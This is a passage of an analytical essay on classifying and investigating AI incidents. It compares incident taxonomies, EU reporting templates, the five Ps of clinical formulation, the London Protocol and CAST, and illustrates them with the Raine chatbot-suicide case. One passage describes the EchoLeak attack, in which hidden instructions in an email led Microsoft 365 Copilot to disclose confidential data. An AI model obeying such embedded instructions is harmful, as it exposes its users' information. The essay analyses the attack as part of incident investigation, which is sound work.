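The three answers about Adam's death come from the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has one field each for entity, intent and timing. Its designers made it to classify risks described in research, and others later applied it to incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The original purpose explains why the entity field is for whatever "is presented as the main cause" of the risk. With a research paper, the coder only has to report what the author thinks, but in a disputed death, the answer depends on whose account the coder has read. The sources attached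 to Incident 1192 are mostly news stories, several of them about the parents' lawsuit, plus one statement from OpenAI. A coder who had only OpenAI's court filing might well have answered "human".

The timing field similarly lets a coder choose only one stage, though the parents allege both hurried testing before the launch and relaxed rules after it.

MIT also has a taxonomy of seven risk domains, from which the program assigned the label "overreliance and unsafe use". This label comes closer to explaining what happened than any of the three causal answers.

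The database records the order of events only in prose, so readers can reconstruct a rough timeline from the entry, but an analysis that only counts fields would miss it. The only incident date is 11 April 2025. The editors add in a note that Adam reportedly began using ChatGPT in late 2024 and that conversations about suicidal thoughts were allegedly documented from January. In the parents' amended complaint, the first mention of such thoughts is earlier, in late autumn.

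### Harms and links

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed its framework to describe harms. Krawczyk and colleagues list four elements of AI harm, all of which must be present: somebody or something harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. Coders then separate tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones, and actual harms from potential ones. The version used by the AI Incident Database has 70 criteria, including sector, location and dates.

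Before including a case, a CSET coder therefore has to answer the hardest causal question, whether the AI is linked to the harm, and then has little room to explain the answer. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies this link. The framework is meant to describe the consequences of incidents, so this approach is a weakness only if one expects it to explain why they happened.

The OECD's scheme goes further into causes. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four existing sources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. One of the seven is how the AI system relates to the incident. The person submitting a report can tick any of these and add an explanation:

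- direct cause, meaning that the system was the primary reason for the incident
- contributing factor, meaning that it played a secondary role
- failure to act, such as a fraud detector that misses a suspicious payment
- overreliance and intentional misuse
- human error by a developer, operator or user
- failure to comply with the law

Submitters can tick more than one option, so an incident can be recorded with several causes. The fourth option is awkward because people who disagree about the cause could both tick it. OpenAI's lawyers say that Adam misused ChatGPT, and his parents say that its design made him depend on it. If both sides ticked that option, only the explanation would show that they disagree.

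At least three entries in the OECD's press monitor appear to concern Adam's death. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) covers the original lawsuit. According to *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), the chatbot's outputs played a "pivotal role". *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) describes a malfunction or design failure as a "direct contributing factor".

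An AI system wrote these phrases, which differ slightly in meaning, when no court had ruled on the cause. One entry records OpenAI's denial but keeps the classification. That is reasonable for deciding whether a case belongs in a monitor, but a researcher shouldn't treat the classification as a finding about cause. A researcher would also have to merge the three entries before counting deaths.

### What companies must report in Europe

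Journalists and volunteers supply most of the information in these databases. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents themselves, under two sets of rules.

One set covers the high-risk uses of AI listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, which include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit. The list does not clearly include a teenager confiding in a general chatbot. The draft form for high-risk uses, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a box for the company to describe what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". In its final report, the company adds its view of "possible root causes /causative factors". Other fields cover corrective actions and whether the company has reviewed its risk assessment.

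The plural "causes" is encouraging, but the form provides only a blank text box for describing them. A company could enter a complete formulation or only the words "user misuse". Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

The Commission released this form for consultation in September 2025 (European Commission, 2025, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*) and does not appear to have published a final version. The duty to report was due to start in August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of changes to the Act, which Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) dismisses as mostly a way of buying time. The deadline for most high-risk uses is now 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance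 Reprieve*), so few companies are likely to need the form before then.

The other set of rules, which matters more for chatbots, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Companies report to the Commission's AI Office. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the form to 4 November 2025. The form follows a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act.

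act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what the code requires. The first report must cover the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events that led to it, the model, the evidence and the company's response. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then it must have added a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses.

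This is the closest of the official schemes to a formulation, because the company has to put events in order, look for safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and revise its account as evidence comes in.

However, the root cause analysis covers only the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs. A company therefore has to explain why its chatbot wrote something harmful, but not why the reply harmed one user when similar replies did not harm others. The company could comply without finding out whether the user had slept or had anyone else to talk to.

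The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mills. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

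Few other places require anything similar. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), as of May 2026 only California had mandatory reporting rules specific to AI, with New York's due to take effect in 2027. Those rules cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so a death like Adam's would not have to be reported.

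### The Raine case in each scheme

The table below codes the Raine case in all six schemes, without treating allegations as established facts. Only the MIT row is a published coding. The other rows apply each scheme's instructions in plain words, and the two European rows are hypothetical because Adam died in the United States.

| Scheme | Entry for the Raine case | Five-P entries with no field of their own |
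|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: conversation (known). Technology: language model (known). Failures: flattery, and safeguards that weaken in long conversations (both potential) | Everything about the user, the company and the setting |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; after release | Nearly all, because the coder names one main cause |
| CSET framework | A tangible harm that occurred, the death of a ChatGPT user | Every cause except the AI system |
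| OECD criteria | Contributing factor; failure to act; overreliance and intentional misuse. Action taken: parental controls | Earlier suicidal thoughts; unanswered requests for help; referrals to help |
| EU high-risk template | OpenAI's own account of possible root causes | All, though OpenAI could mention any of them |
| EU general-purpose code | Chain of events from late 2024; replies about suicide; rules relaxed in February 2025; safeguards that failed | Earlier suicidal thoughts; unanswered requests for help |
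| Five Ps | Predisposing: earlier suicidal thoughts, the model's memory and flattery, short testing. Precipitating: relaxed rules. Perpetuating: the conversations, harmful replies, unanswered requests for help, alleged misuse. Protective: referrals, unreliable safeguards | None |

The schemes also differ in the kinds of causal information they can hold:

| Scheme | Several causes? | Order in time? | Perpetuating factors? | Protective factors? |
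|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Yes, if technical | No | No | Only as technical failures |
| MIT causal taxonomy | No | Only before or after release | No | No |
| CSET framework | No | Dates of the incident only | No | No |
| OECD criteria | Yes | Date of first known occurrence only | No | Failures to act, and actions taken afterwards |
| EU high-risk template | Yes, in free text | Start, end and detection dates | No | Corrective actions afterwards |
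| EU general-purpose code | Yes | Yes, as a chain of events | Only within the chain | Yes, if they failed or somebody got round them |
| Five Ps | Yes | Roughly: before, at and after the start | Yes | Yes |

None of the six schemes has a field for what kept a harm going. In the Raine case, this leaves out the months of conversation about suicide, the one perpetuating factor that neither side disputes. The schemes also give little space to record safeguards that worked or partly worked. The referrals to help that OpenAI cites would fit only in free text.

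### What counting can do

Narratives have the opposite weakness, since even fifty excellent formulations of chatbot-related deaths would not show whether such deaths are a large or small part of the harm that AI does to children.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), including 1,143 from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers coded each incident for the harm to individuals, the harm to society and one "primary failure mode", meaning the failure most directly involved.

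The largest group of harms to individuals concerned how children were depicted or treated. It included 316 cases of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation, together a third of all the incidents. Self-harm was the main harm in 69 incidents. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no warning or time limit for its users could have addressed the girls' vulnerabilities. An analyst who studied only chatbot conversations might not have considered children harmed by other people's use of an app.

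| Group of primary failure modes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or used the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the most commonly reported harms, and the counts support this. Models may still have played a part in more than 15% of incidents, because the researchers allowed only one failure per incident, which makes the shares add up to 100%. Subtracting the other groups' shares to find the models' contribution would be a mistake, as it was when critics subtracted the shares of cancer due to smoking and diet to find what was left for other causes.

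Two of the study's examples show how the choice of a primary failure affects what its totals record. A weapons detector at an American school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The researchers coded this as a model failure, although they attributed the incident's severity to the lack of a human check before the police responded. For the death of Sewell Setzer, they coded the primary failure as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". They also noted that the app did not direct him to crisis help and that it offered a minor emotionally intimate conversations. These notes resemble the start of a formulation, but the totals do not include them.

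The coders also found failures harder to label than harms. In a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By the usual convention, 0.67 is just high enough to support tentative conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

Counts of news stories can also mislead because they rise when journalists become more interested or when more people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. If harmful conversations double while all conversations triple, harm per conversation falls by a third even though total harm rises. A regulator would want to know both the total and the rate, and a formulation of a single case can't provide either.

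A program searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 were individual deaths, but the 12 from 2025 represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations, because a few entries described many users at once. Anyone who uses the database to measure harm therefore has to know what each entry represents.

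The larger obstacle is that most of the labels are missing. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues reported that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies and that none had been applied to the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only basic facts, such as the date, the company and who was harmed. Labels are missing because adding them takes so much work. Filling in CSET's 70 criteria for 1,366 incidents would mean almost 96,000 answers, and an expert would have to infer many of the technical causes for Goals, Methods and Failures. A program can easily apply the MIT taxonomy, as one did for Adam, partly because the taxonomy requires so little information.

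### Could the Ps become fields?

A database could store the five Ps by giving each factor its own record, linked to the incident, with a short description, its P, its level, its date, its source and its status. This would be better than adding four columns, because the formulation of Adam's case has four perpetuating factors at different levels, and a single tick under "perpetuating" would not distinguish between them. Adam's case would have ten such records. Researchers could then count how many incidents involved a safeguard that failed in a long conversation. The shares for different factors could add up to more than 100%, because one incident can have several factors.

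The Ps might also last longer than some existing labels because they don't name any technology. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Some projects already code causal roles. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as produce text. Every record includes a causal role, such as the agent acting itself or a person acting on its output. Where the sources don't settle a field, the record marks the information as missing.

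The curators flagged 113 of the causal roles as debatable. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved real harm, and excluding the debatable ones lowered this only to 32%. If every debatable label were wrong in the same direction, the figure could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. An uncertain field can therefore still be useful if coders mark the uncertainty.

The registry has fields for what guardrails were in place and whether they failed, but Kumar and colleagues left the results out of their statistics because too few sources reported this information. A field for protective factors would probably have the same problem. Perpetuating factors could be even harder to record, since news stories focus on the day of the incident and seldom describe the preceding months in detail.

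Coders can record more about causes when they have the conversations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied 10,371 posts and excerpts in which the companion chatbot Replika behaved harmfully. They distinguished four roles for the chatbot (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler) according to how much it initiated the harmful exchange and how much it took part. This resembles separating what set off a harm from what kept it going. But the excerpts were screenshots that users had chosen to post on Reddit. They usually showed only a few exchanges, so they couldn't show what sustained a problem over several months.

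Even with complete fields, a database would lose some of what makes a formulation useful, most obviously the links between factors. It would list Martin's late-night chats and his lost sleep as two separate perpetuating factors, and a reader couldn't tell that each made the other worse. A database could also store links, but coders would then have to agree on every link as well as every factor.

Which P a factor falls under also depends on the presenting problem. A coder who starts from Adam's suicidal crisis will record his conversations with ChatGPT as a perpetuating factor, while one who starts from his death will record them as predisposing, so their totals for each P are not comparable. The database would need a rule for choosing the presenting problem for each type of harm, such as always starting from the first recorded sign of a crisis.

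Adding fields for causes to an incident database could also bring back the problem of blaming the victim. The database would record a user's vulnerability separately from the product's response to it, so "recurring suicidal thoughts: predisposing, user" would appear by itself in searches and charts. The entry would also be public and attached to a named teenager.

I would add only a few fields to the existing schemes: when the harm began and ended, whether anything is known to have kept it going, and whether each relevant safeguard was missing, failed or worked. Each field would need an "unknown" option, which coders would probably use often. Analysts could write full formulations for only a small sample of incidents and link them to the database by incident number.

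The counts could help analysts choose that sample. For example, Jiao and colleagues coded 146 incidents as overreliance or misleading design. Analysts would learn more about what usually goes wrong by formulating twenty of these, chosen at random from those where they could get the evidence, than by formulating the twenty with the most press coverage.

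## Accident-investigation methods that already use several causes

Analysts who want to study twenty AI incidents in depth could use methods from accident investigation instead of borrowing one from psychiatry. Investigators of plane crashes and chemical explosions stopped looking for a single cause decades ago. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers such as Jens Rasmussen and James Reason showed how much managers' and designers' decisions contributed to accidents that happened long afterwards. The five Ps therefore have to add something to the methods that safety investigators already use, as well as improve on headlines that blame "the chatbot" or "the illness".

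### The trouble with root cause analysis

Hospitals have been slower to adopt methods that look for several causes. Many investigate serious errors with root cause analysis, a loose term for working back from an event to its underlying causes. Vincent, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*, call the term misleading because it implies that an incident has only one or a few root causes. They also think it encourages investigators to look backwards, when their main purpose should be to make future patients safer.

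The way hospitals used root cause analysis probably did more damage than its name. Many had to produce so many compulsory reports that the reports became repetitive and their recommendations formulaic. A large organisation can collect hundreds of recommendations a year, far too many to check whether they worked. Some are also weak, such as reminding staff to be careful, which tends to achieve less than changing the equipment to make the mistake impossible. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, adds that in-depth analyses in healthcare often focus on the errors of frontline staff and blame them.

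*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, calls the appeal of a single root cause "root cause seduction". Finding one gives people an illusion of control, so they fix a symptom and then have the same accident again.

In 2022 NHS England introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to replace its Serious Incident Framework. Under the old framework, hospitals had to investigate every incident that counted as serious. They now have much more freedom to choose to investigate the incidents they would learn most from, and the new framework encourages them to study similar incidents together. For example, a hospital where patients keep falling at night can examine twenty falls together instead of writing a separate report on each.

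NHS England's *Contributory and mitigating factors classification*, a checklist for these reviews, covers much of what clinicians put in a formulation, including the patient's mental health, life events, support networks and "social protective factors". It also includes staff incentive schemes and the economic and regulatory context, which Martin's grid left out. But its headings don't separate factors by time. Martin's job loss would go under "life events" and his living alone under "living accommodation", both in the same group of social factors.

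The history of root cause analysis also shows a risk in asking companies to use the five Ps. A company that had to complete a grid for every complaint would soon have thousands of grids with the same generic entries, such as "vulnerable user" and "improve safeguards".

### The London Protocol

Vincent and colleagues' own method, the London Protocol, dates from 2004. In the 2024 version, a full review goes roughly like this:

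1. Look after the patient, the family and the staff, and find out whether the family wants to take part.
2. Decide how far back to look and whom to interview.
3. Collect the records, visit the place where it happened and interview people.
4. Write a chronology that continues into the aftermath.
5. List what went well and the "care management problems", meaning significant problems in the patient's care.
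6. Work out which safeguards existed and why each one succeeded or failed.
7. Look for the factors that contributed to each important problem, at eight levels.
8. Choose a few recommendations, and give each one an owner, a deadline and a way of checking whether it worked.

The problems in step 5 have to be specific, such as "nobody told the surgeon about the latex allergy", as they do under the five rules of causation.

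Step 2 can change which problems the review finds. Vincent and colleagues describe a woman who arrives at a maternity unit in early labour. Monitoring shows that the baby is in distress, and doctors perform an emergency caesarean, but the baby is born in extremely poor condition. Reviewers might study only the last hours before the birth, but the more important problem may have been too little monitoring during the pregnancy.

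The eight levels in step 7 run from the patient to the national economy. The original framework had seven, and the revision has eight because devices, digital applications and AI have become much more important in healthcare. The last column of the table below applies the levels to Martin.

| Level | Examples from healthcare | In Martin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Illness, distress, language | His father's illness, his short sleep |
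| Individual staff | Knowledge and experience | The engineer who left the break reminder out of the phone app |
| Task | Clear and current procedures | The release checklist with no phone test |
| Technology | Design of screens and software | The model's tendency to agree, chat memory |
| Team | Communication and supervision | Whether the app team and the safety team talked to each other |
| Working environment | Workload, staffing, equipment | The hurry before the release |
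| Organisation | Budgets, policies, safety culture | The decision not to test very long conversations |
| Institutional context | Regulation, finances, politics | Whether any rule required such tests |

Martin's grid put most of the company's side of this into a single row and contained nothing about teams or regulation. Regulators would have gone in the "setting" row, along with his sister. A reviewer who worked through the eight levels would at least have had to consider both teams and regulation.

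The levels don't separate early factors from late ones, so his father's illness and his own sleepless week appear together under "patient". The chronology partly makes up for this. The 2024 version also allows for much longer periods than before, and reviewers assess the contributory factors at different points in a patient's journey. Step 6 covers protective factors, including those that worked, but no step covers what kept a problem going once it had started.

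A full review needs at least two people, one who knows the clinical setting and one who knows how to investigate. A team can also use the same ideas in a five- to ten-minute discussion, so the protocol is less of a burden than it looks from the list of steps.

### CAST and the question of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Investigators using traditional methods look for the part that failed, but an accident can happen when every part does what its designers intended. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) shows this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

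Operators were restarting a reactor there by warming it with a chemical called ethylbenzene. An automatic system worked as intended and closed a line to keep liquid out of the plant's flare, but this also trapped gas in the reactor. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Designers and operators had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. An AI company could make a similar mistake by relying on safety tests of an earlier version of its model.

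Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. A controller is a person, an organisation or a computer program that acts to keep something within safe limits. It needs feedback about what is happening, and it acts on a picture of the situation (a "mental model" if the controller is a person) that may be wrong. For each controller, a CAST analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the errors in its picture of the situation, and the circumstances in which it acted. The last two help the analyst understand why an action that looks foolish in hindsight seemed sensible at the time.

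MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of Comair Flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after the pilots took off from a runway that was too short. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The pilots believed they were on the right runway, and their airport chart did not show how construction had changed the route to it. A tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs alone. The official guidance to use two people was only verbal, and managers at the airport's control facility took it as a preference. The airport authority thought complying with federal guidelines made the airport safe enough. The federal office that oversaw the construction plans had not required a pilot to attend the safety meetings.

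An investigator who looked only at the pilots could only recommend ways to improve pilots' performance. Using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), she also examines the chart, the staffing and the meetings, any of which could contribute to another crew's mistake.

### A hundred AI incidents and one hospital algorithm

Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied Leveson's approach to AI in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They examined 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, concentrating on tangible harms and near misses, and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. A loss is the harm, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to it.

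The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly involving mobile AI systems, often because the system had not kept a safe distance from something. People also lost freedom, income or benefits, mainly where AI supported decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The usual hazards there were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit. Walsh and Schulker note that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, though the unsafe actions behind them may be. The coding can help investigators decide where to look for hazards, but it doesn't explain any one incident.

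One analysis examined a single case in full. An American health system offered extra care to patients with complex needs but could afford only limited places. Developers trained an algorithm on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and used those costs as a stand-in for medical need. The hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use medical services less than they need to, so their claims make them look healthier than they are.

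After assembling these facts, Walsh and Schulker drew a diagram of who controlled what and went through the controllers one by one:

| Controller | Part in the harm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted a poor stand-in for need | They couldn't see how it worked and had no feedback on its effects |
| Engineers | Chose the stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure available and got no feedback |
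| Algorithm | Failed to enrol patients with complex needs | It was predicting claims |
| Doctors | Failed to enrol them too | The model made some decisions automatically, and doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias |

They then looked for faults in the structure as a whole. The algorithm had a lot of authority, nobody measured how its decisions affected different groups, and the engineers needed information about patients that the doctors and administrators had.

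The last step produced four recommendations. Medical experts and a diverse panel should help design and review the algorithm. It should predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Its decisions should be published in a form that shows differences between groups without identifying patients. The hospitals should consider giving it a different role, such as advising doctors or checking their decisions. Walsh and Schulker warn that this would help only if the doctors didn't share the algorithm's bias.

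"It predicted cost instead of need" is a good single-cause explanation here, and it leads directly to the second recommendation. CAST also explains why competent people chose and approved that measure, which matters for the next algorithm. The diagram stops at the administrators and includes no regulator or insurer, although Leveson's method has room for both. An analyst usually has to interview engineers to learn what they knew, because published accounts seldom include it.

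The five Ps would fit this case badly, because the harm had no onset in any one patient's life and the important history was that of a whole population. The "perpetuating" heading would still be useful, because it might lead an analyst to check for a feedback loop. Patients whom the algorithm leaves out receive less care, so they may make fewer claims, and a model retrained on those claims could rate them as healthy again. Walsh and Schulker's analysis does not include this loop, and it may not have occurred, but a hospital could look for it in the data.

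Leveson's theory also includes STPA, a method for finding hazards before anyone gets hurt. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI systems and the way companies develop them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the theory to failures that arise from governance.

### A framework for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, presents a framework for systems that act as well as write, for example by making purchases or editing code. The framework sorts causes into three kinds.

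System factors come from how a company builds the agent: its training data and feedback, the way it learns, its system prompt, and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors concern the particular job, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are faults in the agent's behaviour while it works, and they come closest to the incident.

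The cognitive errors have four subtypes. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscribers need regular billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error-handling code (action). The labels describe what the agent did and don't imply that it has a human-like mind.

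To find out which factors were present, investigators need three kinds of record:

- activity logs, with everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it
- system documentation, including change logs, and sometimes access to the same version of the model
- information about the tools, such as what they allowed the agent to do and what errors they returned

Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs and the exact model version in the incident report, and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask. Many companies keep logs only briefly. Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days, which may be long enough to investigate a mistaken purchase but would be too short for a harm like Martin's, which built up over two months.

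The main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after they reported it. The system factor was that the software around the model caught neither the hidden instructions nor the disclosure. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less certain: Copilot may have mistaken the email's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those errors could need different remedies, and without the logs an outsider can't tell which occurred.

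The framework uses the clinical words "predispose" for system factors and "precipitate" for contextual ones but, as the Grok case showed, it divides factors by where they lie. For months before an incident, an agent may have had more access to someone's computer than it needed. That access is a contextual factor in the framework but a predisposing one under the five Ps. The EchoLeak email would be a precipitating factor under either scheme.

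The framework has no category for perpetuating or protective factors. The closest it comes to a perpetuating factor is a type of error listed in its appendix, an agent's failure to respond to feedback from its tools, which could keep it repeating a mistake. It covers safeguards that fail, such as a security scanner that misses a malicious instruction, but has no place to record a safeguard that limited the damage. It treats the user mainly as the person who set the task. These gaps matter little for EchoLeak, but an analyst of Martin's case would have no category for his sleep, his father's illness or his sister.

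### What the five Ps add and what they lack

| | London Protocol | CAST | Framework for AI agents | Five Ps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | In the chronology | In the account of events | Partly | In the headings |
| What keeps a harm going | No heading | Feedback loops can show it | No category | Yes |
| Safeguards that worked | Yes | Yes, as controls | No | Yes |
| History of the person harmed | Yes | Only if the analyst adds it | No | Yes |
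| Why the company acted as it did | Yes, at several levels | Yes, controller by controller | Only its design choices | Only if the analyst asks |
| Regulators and incentives | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the analyst asks |

The clearest advantage of the five Ps is the heading for perpetuating factors, which explain why a harm continues in the same person. Accident investigators probably lack this heading because a plane crash is over in seconds, so almost everything worth explaining happens before it. Leveson's systemic causes, such as complacency or a badly managed change, explain why similar accidents happen again to different people. Martin's company needs both kinds of explanation, since it wants to know why he stayed ill and whether other users will become ill too.

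CAST could probably represent Martin's loop. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) includes causal loops among the structures that systems theory can describe. Martin would be a controller who acts on a mistaken picture of the world, and the chatbot would be like a faulty gauge that always shows the reading he expects. His sister's visit would be feedback from a different instrument. However, an analyst who had learned CAST on aviation and nuclear accidents might never think to draw the user as a controller.

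The five Ps also show when each cause arose, though this is a smaller advantage because every serious investigator writes a chronology. The list of causes itself shows the order, so a reader can see at once that the job loss came at the start and the three-week wait came later. This may be especially helpful for AI incidents, whose causes can arise throughout a system's life, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) notes.

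Including the user's own history gives clinical formulation an advantage over CAST and the framework for AI agents, but little advantage over hospital methods. The London Protocol starts with the patient, and the NHS checklist has more entries on a patient's circumstances than most formulations would.

The five Ps don't provide a way to find out why an organisation behaved as it did. Martin's analyst stopped at the checklist, which lacked a phone test, and did not look into the company's hurry. A CAST analyst would have looked into it, with good reason. If the hurry also explains why nobody tested long conversations, it explains two of the factors in the grid, and adding a phone test to the checklist addresses only one of them. The company might need to give its safety team the power to delay a release. The stopping rule therefore needs an exception for cases where one decision explains several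 factors, and the analyst should check for this before stopping.

Incentives are easy to miss for the same reason. Martin's grid records that evening notifications invited him back, but not who sent them or why. Suppose the company judged the notifications team by how many users returned each evening. The team would have had a reason to send more notifications, and would have counted Martin's worst nights as successes. A CAST analyst would probably discover this when she asked what feedback the team received. Someone using the five Ps could ask the same question, but "company" is a single row, and somebody in a hurry will fill it with the company's most obvious omission.

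Martin's grid does not include regulators. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, Dutch inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right written procedures, partly because their resources were limited. An AI regulator that relies on companies' own reports could have the same weakness, and studying factors in one user's life, such as sleep, would not reveal it.

### Would one more question be enough?

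If the perpetuating heading is the main thing the five Ps add, investigators could include it in a method they already use. After step 7 of the London Protocol, for example, they could ask what kept the harm going after it began and what would have ended it sooner.

This seems to work in Martin's case. From the earlier steps, the reviewers would already have his family history, the dates, the failed reminder and his sister's call. In answering the new question, they would find the replies, the stored memories, the short sleep and the wait for an appointment. They would miss very little of what the five Ps cover, and they would learn more about the company.

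Reviewers should ask this question at each of the eight levels, because otherwise the answer is likely to be that the user kept using the chatbot. They should also look for interruptions, such as the three days when his phone was broken. They could skip the question for EchoLeak or a car crash.

A company or regulator would therefore probably do better with the London Protocol and this extra question than with the five Ps. CAST would be worth the additional work when several organisations share control, or when the same kind of incident keeps happening. This judgement is based on the design of the methods, because nobody appears to have given the same AI incident to teams using different ones. Leveson reports very few scientific comparisons even of the older engineering methods for finding hazards, and many of those compared experts in one method with beginners in another. It is also unclear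 how far two teams using the same method would agree.

A psychiatrist, by contrast, can't interview a company's engineers or diagram its management, and she has a patient to treat this week. She may already know the five Ps, which help her identify what she can change. In a case like that of the woman who was looking for her brother, the hospital and OpenAI could at least share a timeline, if the patient agreed. It would list the hospital's dates for her sleep and symptoms alongside the company's dates for the model and its replies.

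## Whether analysts agree and whether formulation helps

If two analysts working separately on Martin's file disagreed, one blaming his lost sleep and the other the chatbot's memory, the company's choice of remedy would depend on which analyst it hired. Even if they agreed, their analysis would be useful only if it led someone to act better. Nobody appears to have tested whether analysts agree, or whether their analysis helps, when the five Ps are applied to AI incidents. Researchers have been testing whether clinicians agree about patients since the 1960s, and have more recently asked whether formulation helps the patients.

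### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. If two analysts each sort the same 100 factors under four headings and choose the same heading for 60, their agreement is 60%, but some of that is luck. If each puts 40 factors under "perpetuating", 30 under "predisposing", 20 under "precipitating" and 10 under "protective", two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, or 30% of the factors.

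Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

Conventions differ on whether 0.43 is good enough. Spencer cites one set of cutoffs used in psychology under which it would be "fair", and a stricter set for clinical research under which anything below 0.60 is inadequate. When people give ratings on a scale instead of choosing categories, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 again means perfect.

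Kappa is easy to apply when analysts choose from a fixed list, but a formulation is mostly free text, so someone has to decide whether "poor sleep" and "stayed up chatting" are the same factor. A lenient judge can make analysts look reliable even when they disagree.

### Clinicians agree about what they can see

Flinn, Braham and das Nair (2014), in *How reliable are case formulations?*, reviewed 18 studies and found agreement ranging from virtually none to substantial. Spencer extended the review to 32 studies and found a similar range. She could not combine the results into one figure, partly because the studies measured agreement in five ways. Flinn and colleagues concluded, with reservations about the methods, that psychodynamic formulations were more reliable than cognitive ones, while Spencer found the reverse.

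Across the studies, clinicians tend to agree fairly well about what a patient does and feels, but less well about the beliefs or mechanisms behind it.

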